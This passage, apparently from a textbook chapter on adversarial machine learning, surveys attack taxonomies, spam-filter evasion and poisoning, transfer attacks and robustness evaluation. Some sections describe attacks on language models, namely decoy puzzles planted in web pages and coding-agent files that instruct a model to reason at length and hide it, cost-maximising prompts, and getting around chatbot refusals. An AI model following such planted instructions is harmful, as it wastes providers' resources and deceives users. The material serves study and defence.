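Nearly every classification uses the terms integrity, availability and confidentiality, but the boundary between the first two has moved. Barreno and colleagues, and later Huang and colleagues, define an integrity attack as one that produces false negatives, meaning that something harmful passes as normal. They define an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, whether false negatives or false positives, that the system becomes useless. But Huang and colleagues also describe availability attacks as blocking harmless cases, without requiring many errors.

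The false-negative rule works for spam filters and intrusion detectors, where one class is harmful. It doesn't apply to a vision system that mistakes laundry detergent for a cup, because that error is neither a false negative nor a false positive. Biggio and Roli's later definition doesn't need a harmful class. Under it, an attack violates integrity if it leaves normal operation intact, and availability if legitimate users lose functions they normally have.

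NIST defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of other users' "timely and reliable access" to the service. An integrity violation makes the system perform its intended purpose badly and give results that suit the attacker. The third category is privacy compromise. NIST acknowledges that "confidentiality" is the usual word in computer security, and explains that researchers in this field have tended to use "privacy" for both the theft of a model's weights or design and the exposure of its training data. Barreno and colleagues' first version of the classification had no such category.

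The focused attack on SpamBayes shows how much the choice of definition matters. The attacker knows that a particular genuine e-mail is coming, such as a rival's bid for a contract, and can guess some of its words. They send spam containing those words. When SpamBayes trains on it, the words' spam scores rise, and the filter is more likely to block the bid when it arrives. Huang and colleagues tested this with 200 target messages and an attacker who had a 50% chance of guessing each word.

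| Scheme | Integrity | Availability | Focused attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | harmful cases pass as normal | errors make the system unusable; harmless cases get blocked | availability |
| Biggio and Roli | errors that leave normal operation intact | errors that disrupt it | integrity, if losing one e-mail counts as normal operation |
| NIST | results that suit the attacker | others lose timely, reliable access | integrity, as targeted poisoning |

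NIST's placement seems more useful for a defender. The focused attack has the same formula as an integrity attack, with one message in T, and defenders discover it the same way, since the filter's overall error rate barely changes. But the filter did deny a service to the company that never received the bid, and Huang and colleagues' label describes that loss accurately.

The features also limit how narrowly an attacker can aim. The four-word filter gives all three invitations in the table the same score, so an attacker cannot make it block one without blocking the others. A focused attack works only if the filter uses enough words to distinguish the victim's message from similar ones.

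The evasion attack that got all the spam past the four-word filter, and raised its error rate to 60%, poses the opposite difficulty. It is still an integrity violation by the false-negative rule. Biggio and Roli's rule also requires that an integrity violation leave the system operating normally, which is hard to say of this filter. Yet their chart of attacks lists all evasion under integrity and leaves the cell for test-time attacks on availability blank.

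*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for rating the risks to a system through a questionnaire, separates integrity and availability further. Its sample question on integrity is about wrong outputs for specific inputs, and the one on availability is about extra use of computing resources. The dictionary attack that made SpamBayes useless, which Huang and colleagues regard as the standard availability attack, fits neither question well.

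For models that generate text or images, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement. The attacker tries to get around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, such as training a chatbot to refuse certain requests. If B is the set of outputs the restrictions should prevent, the attacker maximises the probability that the model's answer falls in B. NIST describes the restrictions as protection against harm to others, so the victim may be someone who has never used the system. NIST also widens its definition of privacy for these models, so the secret may be a document that the model consults while answering, which is part of neither D nor w.

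### Inputs that waste computation

An attacker who can only send inputs has no way to slow down the four-word filter. It does the same few multiplications and additions for every message. Many neural networks do more work on some inputs than on others of the same size, and the attacker can look for the most expensive one:

$$\max_{x'\in\Phi}\; C(x';w)$$

C is the energy or time the model uses to process x′, and Φ contains only inputs of a fixed size. Without this limit, the best attack would be to send an enormous input, which a server can easily refuse.

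In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) named such inputs for their ability to soak up energy, and gave two reasons why some inputs take more energy to process than others. The first is that many networks set negative internal values to zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that leaves few zeros uses more energy. The second applies to language models and gives attackers more scope. These models break text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and a translation model produces its output one token at a time until it generates an end marker, so more input tokens and a longer translation both mean more work. "Athazagoraphobia" has 16 letters and becomes four tokens, but with one letter mistyped it becomes seven, and a 16-character string of letters and slashes can become 16.

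Inputs from Shumailov and colleagues often raised energy use and delay about thirtyfold on language models, but had a smaller effect on image models. A 50-character text sent to Microsoft's Azure translator took 6 seconds instead of 1 millisecond. This 6,000-fold increase depends heavily on the tiny starting value, but six seconds is still a long wait for a short sentence. The researchers assumed no limit on the rate of requests.

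Shumailov and colleagues called their attack the first denial-of-service attack on the machine learning part of a system, to their knowledge. Huang and colleagues had already written that the SpamBayes attack "created a powerful denial of service". Both claims can be right, because Shumailov and colleagues define availability in terms of delay, while Huang and colleagues also count errors. Shumailov and colleagues concede that poisoning could "perhaps" count, if reduced accuracy makes a system less available.

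An attacker can also do the same damage during training. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on training that made a model use more energy and time on every input it later received. The attacker needs to control only a few of the updates to the model, as a contractor hired to train it would. The attack cancelled nearly all the savings from specialised chips. So we cannot tell from the property an attack violates whether the attacker reached the training data or only the inputs.

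Reasoning models have made the problem much more expensive. These language models write out a long chain of working, often hidden from the user, before they answer, and they decide for themselves how long it should be. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, attacked applications that read web pages or other outside material. They planted a decoy puzzle in a page, with instructions that made the model solve it and then answer the user's real question without mentioning it. With q the question, z the planted page and z₀ the original one, the attack is

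$$\max_{z\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{reasoning tokens on }(q,z)\,]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{answer}(q,z)\approx\text{answer}(q,z_0)$$

Here the constraint protects the answers themselves. A wrong answer might make the user complain, whereas hardly anyone inspects hidden reasoning.

Reasoning tokens rose 13-fold on FreshQA and 46-fold on SQuAD, two sets of factual questions. Three early reasoning models spent an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the puzzles that are hard for people did not work best. Decoys hidden in the files that coding agents read raised the agents' token use up to 17-fold. At the $270 per million output tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, an extra 20,000 tokens cost $5.40 per question. If users have a flat subscription, the company running the application pays for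 those tokens.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, put the attacker in the position of an ordinary subscriber who sends the expensive prompts directly. The attacker maximises the expected cost of a request,

$$\max_{x\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,\kappa\,(L_{\text{in}}+L_{\text{reason}}(x)+L_{\text{out}}(x))\,]$$

where the three lengths count the tokens in the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, and κ is the cost per token. They trained a model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles and tried them on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The reasoning models among them produced 19,263 reasoning tokens on average, and across all ten the output was six to seven times as long as for ordinary questions.

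Liu and colleagues also report an amplification ratio, the number of tokens generated per token of prompt. They argue that the shortest prompts that work are best for the attacker because they maximise this ratio and therefore the provider's cost. Their own cost formula shows that a higher ratio need not mean a higher cost. If the provider stops every answer at a fixed length, cutting the prompt from 256 tokens to 128 doubles the ratio but slightly reduces the provider's cost. The ratio and the cost also diverge in the experiments, where prompts of up to 256 tokens produced the longest reasoning, while Liu and colleagues quote an average ratio of 302 for prompts of up to 128. The ratio matters to an attacker who pays by the token, but the attacker they describe is a subscriber with a quota of requests.

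They then simulated a server on which 10% of the requests were malicious and no answer could exceed 32,000 tokens. The malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time, and the server handled roughly half as many ordinary ones. On average, a malicious request must therefore have used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one. If the factor were six or seven, as in the token counts, the share would be 40% to 44%. That would still be a serious loss, but the simulated figure depends on how little computing time the ordinary requests needed.

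Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, warn against reading amplification factors as measures of harm. They define an amplification factor as the resources used by the attacker's input divided by the median for comparable harmless inputs, and they distinguish a model that uses more resources from a system that has failed. One of their examples, the Groundswell attack, targets a program that finds objects in camera images. The program proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards the duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes. In its most aggressive setting, the attack raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, but the total time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

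That was enough to miss the 30-millisecond deadline that Groundswell's designers assumed for self-driving cars. The program also lost 82% of the objects it had found before, so the attack violated integrity as well. Under a stealthier setting of the attack, the program kept 64% of the objects, took 24 milliseconds and met the deadline. The attack made the program miss the deadline only when it also caused errors that a monitor could notice.

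The obvious defence is to limit the work per request, and Gu and colleagues recommend placing such a limit before the compute-heavy step. But a limit may cut short the answers to hard questions, and it gives the attacker another way to do damage. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model that uses up its token allowance on a decoy may return an incomplete answer or none, and that the user may have to pay for it.

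## Attacker capacity: knowledge, permitted changes and budget

An attacker's capacity consists of what they know (K), which changes they can make (Φ), and their budget for data, queries and computing. For example, a spammer who has a copy of the filter's weights has more capacity, and can do more harm, than one who has to guess them, even if both want the same message to reach the same inbox.

Authors divide attacker capacity differently. Biggio and Roli separate knowledge from capability, and under capability they include influence, which is whether the attacker can reach the training data or only the test inputs. NIST also treats knowledge separately, but it lists six capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the test data, the model and the source code, and the other two are query access and "label limit". Label limit is really a restriction, since it describes attackers who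 can plant training examples but cannot choose their labels. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) grades access to data from weak to strong as read, inject, modify and corrupt. Some items fit under more than one heading. In 2014 Biggio, Fumera and Roli counted feedback from the model as knowledge, while NIST counts query access as a capability.

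Influence is easier to handle as a separate axis because it can vary while everything else stays fixed. Anyone can send mail that a filter will later train on, even if they know none of its weights, while someone who steals the weights may be unable to change the training data.

### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who lacks one of them has to use a substitute.

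| Case | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known |
| Grey-box, surrogate data | substitute | known | known | estimated |
| Grey-box, surrogate learner | substitute | known | substitute | estimated |
| Black-box | substitute | partly known | substitute | estimated |

Few real attackers know everything, but testing against one who does gives the designer a worst case. In the grey-box cases, a spammer typically knows which words the filter looks for. The spammer collects mail from a similar source, trains a substitute filter (the surrogate model), and prepares the attack on it, hoping it also works on the real filter.

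Biggio and Roli also call the black-box case "zero knowledge", but they point out that the attacker always knows something. Anyone attacking a spam filter knows that it was trained on mail. The attacker must also have some idea of the features, or the changes will do nothing. In Biggio and Roli's example, adding code that never executes does not affect the decisions of a malware detector that runs programs and monitors their behavior.

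The labels also change meaning from paper to paper. For NIST, a black-box attacker may query the model but has no other information about it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), by Demontis, Melis, Biggio, Roli and colleagues, uses "black-box" for an attacker who knows the features but cannot query the model, which is the surrogate-learner case in the table.

An attack transfers when an input made to fool one model also fools another. Suppose a spammer who doesn't know the weights of the four-word filter trains a surrogate on other mail and gets

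$$\hat f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - 0.5x_3 - 1.5x_4 - 1$$

On the ten training messages the surrogate makes one mistake, just as the real filter does, but it gives "agenda" too much weight and "meeting" too little. The spammer wants to get the message with "winner" and "prize" through. The smallest change that gets past the surrogate is to delete "winner", which lowers the surrogate's score to 0. The real filter gives this version 0.5 and flags it. If the spammer instead makes the two changes that lower the surrogate's score the most, deleting "winner" and adding "agenda", the surrogate's score is −1.5 and the real score is exactly 0, so the message just gets through. With the real weights, the spammer would have added "meeting" instead of "agenda", and the real score would have been −0.5.

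This is why Demontis and colleagues prefer attacks that the surrogate gets wrong with high confidence to attacks that barely cross its boundary. They also set out to explain why attacks transfer at all, and the answer is easiest to see in a linear model whose features can take any value. Let the attacker move the input by a distance of at most ε. The best move against the surrogate follows its weights ŵ, and it lowers the real model's score by

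$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert\,\cos(w,\hat w)$$

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the real model's weight vector, and the cosine is 1 when the two models' weight vectors point in the same direction. For the two spam filters it is 0.9, so the attacker loses a tenth of the effect by working from the surrogate. In nonlinear models, gradients take the place of the weights, and the variability of the surrogate's loss becomes a third factor. If that loss varies sharply, the attacker may settle on a weak spot that only the surrogate has.

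Demontis and colleagues confirmed the analysis for both evasion and poisoning, using handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. Simple surrogate models usually worked better than complex ones. Regularising the target model shrinks its gradients, which makes it harder to attack with either method. NIST still cited this explanation in 2025.

Most work on transfer assumed that the attacker knew the features and only had to guess the algorithm. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) point out in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that security companies often disclose the algorithm and keep some features secret. A commercial malware detector may use a published design with private training data, some well-known features and some secret ones, such as a program's reputation score. Their FAIL model describes an attacker by the **f**eatures they can read, the **a**lgorithm they use, the training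 **i**nstances they have, and their **l**everage, meaning the features they can change. The model therefore covers both the attacker's knowledge and the changes they can make.

An otherwise effective attack can fail because of features the attacker doesn't know about. Suppose the four-word filter also adds 1 to the score of any message from a first-time sender. A spammer who knows only about the four words deletes "winner", adds "meeting" and expects a score of −0.5. The real score is 0.5, and the filter flags the message. To offset the hidden feature, the spammer has to make a third change, adding "agenda", which brings the score to 0. Suciu and colleagues report that an earlier evasion attack was less effective under such limits than previously believed.

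Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) rank the kinds of knowledge an attacker can have. One kind dominates another if the attacker can work out the second from the first. For example, an attacker who has the model's parameters can compute its scores, and one who sees the scores can read off the labels. Some kinds can't be ranked against each other, such as a network's design and a few of its answers, because neither can be worked out from the other. The ranking also covers information about the data, the training procedure and any defence.

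This ordering can be used to check experiments. Extra knowledge can never make the best possible attack worse, because the attacker can ignore it. Yet among the published results that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compare for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, an attack that used only the models' output labels fooled undefended models 99.5% of the time, while one with access to all the parameters managed 97.1%. The gap must therefore come from the attack methods or the test conditions. The papers reporting the two attacks measured the size of a change differently, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum warn that several of their comparisons are uneven. The success rates also include photographs that the models got wrong without any attack, about a quarter of the total.

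Their most surprising finding is that attackers who cannot query the model fooled undefended ImageNet models 93.5% of the time with the best transfer attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the best transfer attack succeeded 92.6% of the time and the best white-box attack almost 100%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer may be easier than people thought. But these attackers trained their surrogates on the real model's training data. They also knew all or part of the procedure used to train it, an assumption that papers on transfer often leave unstated. An attack on CIFAR-10 without that data, or any from the same source, succeeded only 47% of the time, though Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider this figure unreliable because it comes from a single custom-built model. The high success rates therefore apply to an attacker who has D, and are much weaker evidence about a spammer who has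 to collect substitute mail.

### Which changes the attacker can make

Research on images usually defines the allowed set with two limits:

$$\Phi(x)=\{\,x' : d(x,x')\le d_{\max},\;\; x_{lb}\le x'\le x_{ub}\,\}$$

A distance limit caps the total change. Biggio and Roli explain that the measure of distance determines what the result looks like. Some measures favour slight changes to every pixel, which look like a faint blur, and others favour large changes to a few pixels, which look like grains of salt and pepper. A box limit sets a lowest and highest value for each feature. It keeps pixels between 0 and 255, and it can freeze the background of a photograph by setting both values equal to the original.

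Both kinds of limit can apply to the spam example. Allowing at most two changed words is a distance limit, and requiring the word "prize" to stay is a box limit, with a lower bound of 1 on x₂. If the spammer can add words but not remove any, the original message gives the lower bound for every feature.

That spammer cannot get the message with "winner" and "prize" past the filter. Adding both "meeting" and "agenda" lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.0, which the filter still flags, and the spammer has no other words to add. A spammer who may also delete "winner" can replace it with "meeting", as before, which lowers the score to −0.5 and gets the message through. Both spammers change two words, so a distance limit treats the two attacks as equal, but deleting "winner" lowers the score by 2 and no added word lowers it by more than 1.

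The add-only limit applies to many attacks on malware detectors. Deleting code may break the program, but the attacker can safely insert instructions that never run. If the detector counts instructions without running the program, the attacker can raise the counts but not lower them.

An even stricter limit is that the attacker must produce a real message or program with the chosen feature values. In the spam example, the attacker needs a text whose features are (0, 1, 1, 0), such as "Book a meeting to collect your prize". In a filter with thousands of words, "book" and "collect" would probably be features too, and they would change the score in ways the spammer hadn't planned. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls these side-effect features. For software, there is generally no formula for turning feature values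 back into a program, so the attacker has to search among real programs and can follow the gradient only roughly.

Pierazzi and colleagues name four things that an attacker has to settle before the search begins:

- **Available transformations.** These are the edits the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so the attacker checks with a set of tests.
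- **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the object should find nothing odd about it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change has to survive whatever happens before the model sees the object.

An earlier attack on Android malware detection failed on the last point because it added entries to an app's list of declared permissions, and a simple program that removes unused permissions undoes this. A spammer who deletes "winner" and hides "meeting" in white letters on a white background takes the same risk. If the mail provider strips out invisible text before scoring the message, the score is 0.5 and the filter flags it.

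Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack that meets all four conditions by moving working code from one app into another. Using 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded both a leading malware classifier and a version of it hardened against evasion. Making an evasive app took a few minutes on average. They found that capping the total change to the features, as earlier work had done, mattered less for real programs. This makes sense, since nobody compares the modified app with the original.

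Limits can also be too generous to the attacker. Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested a system that identifies people by face and fingerprint together, and allowed impostors to fake only one of the two. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors, 10% of those who faked the face and about 70% of those who faked the fingerprint. They assumed the fakes were perfect copies, because making actual fakes would have been laborious, and they grant that this assumption may be too pessimistic.

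### What the attacker can spend

The remaining limits are on how many training examples an attacker can plant and how many queries they can send. Biggio, Fumera and Roli cap planted examples at half of the training set because they consider it unrealistic for an attacker to control more. The model's owner will notice an attacker who sends too many queries. NIST reports that recent attacks usually evade image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries.

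A budget of queries can make up for missing knowledge. Take a spammer who knows the four words but none of the weights, can change one or two words, must keep "prize", and can see which messages bounce. There are six altered versions of the usual spam to try:

| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| delete "winner" | 0.5 | bounces |
| add "meeting" | 1.5 | bounces |
| add "agenda" | 2.0 | bounces |
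| add both words | 1.0 | bounces |
| delete "winner", add "meeting" | −0.5 | gets through |
| delete "winner", add "agenda" | 0 | gets through |

A spammer who tries the versions in random order needs 2.3 tries on average and at most five, while one who knows the weights needs only one. With thousands of words, there are far too many versions to search blindly, so knowing the weights helps much more.

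Computing power matters most in poisoning, where the attacker has to retrain a model for every batch of planted data it considers. Evasion takes less computation. Demontis and colleagues allowed their gradient method 1,000 steps, but it usually converged after about 100. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses the gradient to pick promising changes to a file, then tests a number of them at each step. Testing more changes per step helped up to a point, then made little difference because the important positions had already been found from the gradient.

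### Security evaluation curves

Because these limits are all matters of degree, a single test gives little information about a model's security. Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots the model's performance against the strength of the attack, measured, for example, by the number of words changed or the share of training data that is planted. At strength zero, the curve shows the ordinary test result.

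A simpler filter that flags every message containing "prize" makes one mistake on the ten training messages, as does the four-word filter. If spammers who know the filter rewrite every spam, changing up to two words, the "prize" filter's error rates depend heavily on whether they can disguise that word, for instance by spelling it "pr1ze". The four-word filter's error rates are the same either way.

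| Words changed | Four-word filter | "Prize" filter, word must stay | "Prize" filter, word can be disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If spammers can disguise "prize", the filters perform equally well at zero changes and at two, but at one change the "prize" filter's error rate is three times as high. A tester who checks only zero changes or only two would miss this difference. If spammers can't disguise the word, the "prize" filter is never worse and is much better at two changes. A curve therefore compares models fairly only for the kinds of change used to produce it.

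Biggio, Fumera and Roli found the same pattern in real mail. They trained eight spam filters on 10,000 messages, using two learning methods and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words, and tested them on the next 10,000. They measured how much spam each filter caught while blocking no more than 10% of wanted mail. Without an attack, the eight filters were nearly indistinguishable. When spammers knew the weights and could change any words, every filter eventually missed all the spam, some after about 30 changes and others after about 50. A logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength, but a test without an attack would have given no reason to choose it.

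In a second experiment, Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained a detector of abnormal network traffic in two settings, one of which fitted the training data more closely. The closer fit did slightly better on clean data but fell behind once about 1% of the training data was malicious, while the looser fit hardly changed until the share passed 30%. The closer fit had formed a narrow peak around each training example, so each planted example made similar traffic look normal. The choice between the settings therefore depends on whether an attacker could plant about 1% of the training data, which is determined by the network rather than the learning method.

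Each point on the curve should give the performance under the worst attack in Φ at that strength, but the tester can measure only the attacks they run. The curve looks too good if the tester uses a weak attack or if the defence blocks the particular attack in the test. To address this, the tester can use adaptive evaluation, which adds the defence to the attacker's knowledge and designs a new attack against it. This isn't yet routine. None of the 83 papers on image attacks that Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered gave the attacker any information about a defence. Defences whose designers tested them only on fixed attacks have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt, as NIST reports for image classifiers and as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* for language models.

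### Do small-distance limits describe real attackers?

Much of this research assumes an attacker who computes gradients and changes an input so slightly that nobody notices. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that such scenarios were abstract and had little to do with any particular security problem. Fenaux and Kerschbaum, who summarise the complaint, think that it still partly holds. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five situations, according to what the attacker must preserve. The altered input may have to be:

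- indistinguishable from the original;
- the same in content, though the change may be visible;
- unsuspicious to a person who looks at it, whatever it started as;
- able to carry some required content, in any form;
- nothing in particular.

A spammer is in the fourth situation, because the message has to sell something but need not resemble any earlier message. A distance limit fits the first situation well and each later one less well.

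Reported cases of evasion mostly involve large, crude changes. NIST cites the identity service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. In a 2022 case, US prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

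Apruzzese and colleagues made the wider claim in the title "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with people from industry and could not identify any attacker who had used gradients in a real attack. NIST describes one of their cases, a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Of 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 as deliberate evasion. The attackers had merely cropped, masked or blurred images.

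This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. Analysts saw those pages because the detector was unsure about them. A well-optimised attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so analysts would never have seen it.

The published catalogues don't settle the question either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. According to the paper, academics carried out some of them without malice, and others would not have achieved anything a real attacker wants. NIST likewise acknowledges that the list's attacks on several commercial malware and e-mail filters were demonstrations by researchers.

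The sceptics' case is particularly strong for some systems, such as the network intrusion detectors studied in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). Outsiders have no access to the model's gradients, the detectors are not built to answer their queries, and the features are so closely linked that changing one alone may produce impossible traffic. The paper considers blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, the most practical attack. It also uses this point to argue that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks are not worthwhile, so it is not a neutral source on this point.

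*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* argues that an attacker doesn't need gradients, because they can try random changes to a file and keep the best one instead of computing which is most promising. This is plausible, but it assumes that the attacker would otherwise follow the same strategy, and it doesn't establish how many more attempts random search would take. The attacker also has to see some result for each attempt, which an intrusion detector may not show.

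The dispute is partly about what a distance limit is for. It is good for measuring a model's sensitivity, and a white-box test shows the worst that can happen within the limit. To predict the losses of a particular mail provider or benefits office, the designer needs to base the set of allowed changes on what its attackers do, which may include wearing wigs. Neither the man with the wigs nor the spammer who tried six versions of a message needed a gradient, so a defence that works by hiding gradients would not have stopped them.

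## Influence over test data: evasion attacks

An exploratory attacker can send inputs to a trained model but cannot access its training data, so the parameters w stay the same. Evasion is an exploratory attack meant to make the model give a wrong answer. For a linear model, finding the size of the smallest input change that causes a wrong answer takes one division.

### The linear case

The four-word filter gives the message with "winner" and "prize" a score of 2.5, and the spammer needs to bring it down to 0. So far each word has been either present or absent, but we now allow the features to take any real value, as they might in a filter that measures how prominent each word is. If the spammer changes the features by δ, the score changes by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change in its feature.

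The effect of a change of a given size depends on the measure of size, or norm. For any norm, the most that a change of size 1 can do to the score is the dual norm of the weights:

$$\lVert w\rVert_* = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

A change of size ε can therefore lower the score by ε‖w‖₊ at most, writing ‖w‖₊ for the dual norm in running text, and some change of that size does so. The smallest change that reaches the boundary then has size

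$$\frac{|f_w(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert_*}$$

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, use this distance for linear classifiers in general. For the running message it gives:

| Measure of size | Dual norm of w | Smallest change | Features afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest change to any feature (maximum norm) | 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
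| straight-line distance (Euclidean norm) | √7.5 ≈ 2.74 | 0.91 | (0.33, 0.5, 0.33, 0.17) |
| sum of all changes | 2 | 1.25 | (−0.25, 1, 0, 0) |

The last row has a negative amount of "winner". If amounts can't go below zero, the spammer has to remove all of "winner" and a third of "prize", a total change of 1.33.

When the maximum norm limits the perturbation, the attacker can change every feature by the full limit, so small changes can add up to a large shift in the score of a model with many features. For example, a linear classifier for 32 by 32 colour images has 3,072 input values, each between 0 and 1. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, the dual norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values, is about 307. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score then raises it by about 3, although 0.01 is less than three steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

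### Searching with gradients

A neural network has no such formula, so the attacker searches for the allowed input with the highest loss:

$$\max_{x'\in\Phi(x)} L(y, f_w(x'))$$

The standard method is projected gradient ascent. Training keeps the data fixed and moves w so that the loss falls, and this attack keeps w fixed and moves the input so that the loss rises. In the maximum norm, each step is

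$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\Phi(x)}\big(x_t+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(y,f_w(x_t))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each feature, and taking its sign makes every change the same size η. This suits the maximum norm, which depends only on the largest change to any feature, so changing all the features by η uses no more of the limit than changing one. The projection then replaces the result with the nearest allowed input, which here means moving any feature that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. With a Euclidean limit, the attacker can follow the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the whole change to length ε if it is longer.

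On the four-word filter, with ε = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the search goes like this:

| Step | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| start | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2.5 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| 3, before projection | (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6) | −0.5 |
| 3, after projection | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

A fourth step would overshoot and be projected back to the same point, so the search is over. In general, the search ends when the projection undoes every step, the gradient is zero, or the attacker runs out of steps. The end point is the best attack in Φ if the model is linear, but it may only be better than nearby points if the model is nonlinear.

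Suppose a filter lowers a message's spam score for quoting earlier correspondence, but only for quotation beyond 30% of the text. If u is the quoted share, a certain spam scores 1 − 10·max(0, u − 0.3), and the spammer can raise u to 0.5, where the score is −1 and the spam gets through. A gradient search that starts at u = 0 never moves because the gradient there is zero, so a careless tester would report that the filter had resisted the attack. A start drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5 has a 40% chance of landing above 0.3, where following the gradient leads to u = 0.5. Five such starts find the attack with 92% probability.

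A failed search therefore proves nothing about the inputs it didn't try. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers defended against evasion, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's reported accuracy if another attack reduces it further. A defence published in 2020, k-winners-take-all, classified 18.50% of images correctly under AutoAttack. More searching, including 30 restarts of one attack, cut this to 7.40%. A defence from 2021 dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers prepared attacks on the network its designers had built it from. Four published defences on the list classify less than 2% of images correctly under AutoAttack itself.

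Some models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient. Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker can then run the same search on a smooth surrogate model.

### The smallest change or the surest mistake

Szegedy and colleagues' work on images posed a different problem, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_w(x')\ne f_w(x)$$

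Here f_w(x) is the model's decision. A maximum-confidence attack instead uses the whole allowance to push the score as far as possible onto the wrong side of the boundary. In the Euclidean norm, the smallest change that gets the example message through is 0.91, which brings its score to exactly 0. A spammer who may change the message by 1.2 can reach −0.79. If the mail provider retrains the filter and the intercept moves from −1 to −0.9, the first altered message scores 0.1 and is blocked, while the second scores −0.69 and still gets through.

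Biggio and Roli object to judging security by minimum-change attacks because these give guarantees only against an average amount of change. The objection holds if the tester reports only the average. With the four features kept between 0 and 1, the nine training messages that the filter classifies correctly lie 0.44 from the boundary on average in the maximum norm, but the spam that says only "prize" gets through after a change of 0.17. But a complete list of exact smallest changes would hold the same information as a security evaluation curve, since the accuracy under changes of up to ε is the share of cases whose smallest change exceeds ε. In practice, nobody has the exact distances for neural networks.

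Biggio and Roli's example comes from the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. A deep network turned each camera image into a list of features, and a second classifier used the features to recognise 28 objects. The attack altered images so that the system mistook one object for another, such as laundry detergent for a cup. One version of the classifier rejected any image whose features lay far from those of known training images. This helped against small changes but caused some extra mistakes when there was no attack. It failed against larger changes because the features of the altered detergent became indistinguishable from those of a cup, although the picture still looked nothing like one. A test that used only small changes would have made the rejection rule seem much more effective than it was. Retraining the second classifier could not have solved the problem, which lay in the network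 that produced the features.

### Robust risk and adversarial training

A designer who expects an attacker bent only on mistakes minimises the robust risk on the training data. Over everything that P can produce, the robust risk is

$$R_\Phi(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in\Phi(x)}L(y,f_w(x'))\Big]$$

With the zero-one loss, it is the ordinary error rate plus the share of cases that the model gets right but an attacker can flip. For example, the four-word filter's error of 0.6 against spammers who change two words is its ordinary error rate of 0.1 plus the 0.5 of cases that the spammers can flip.

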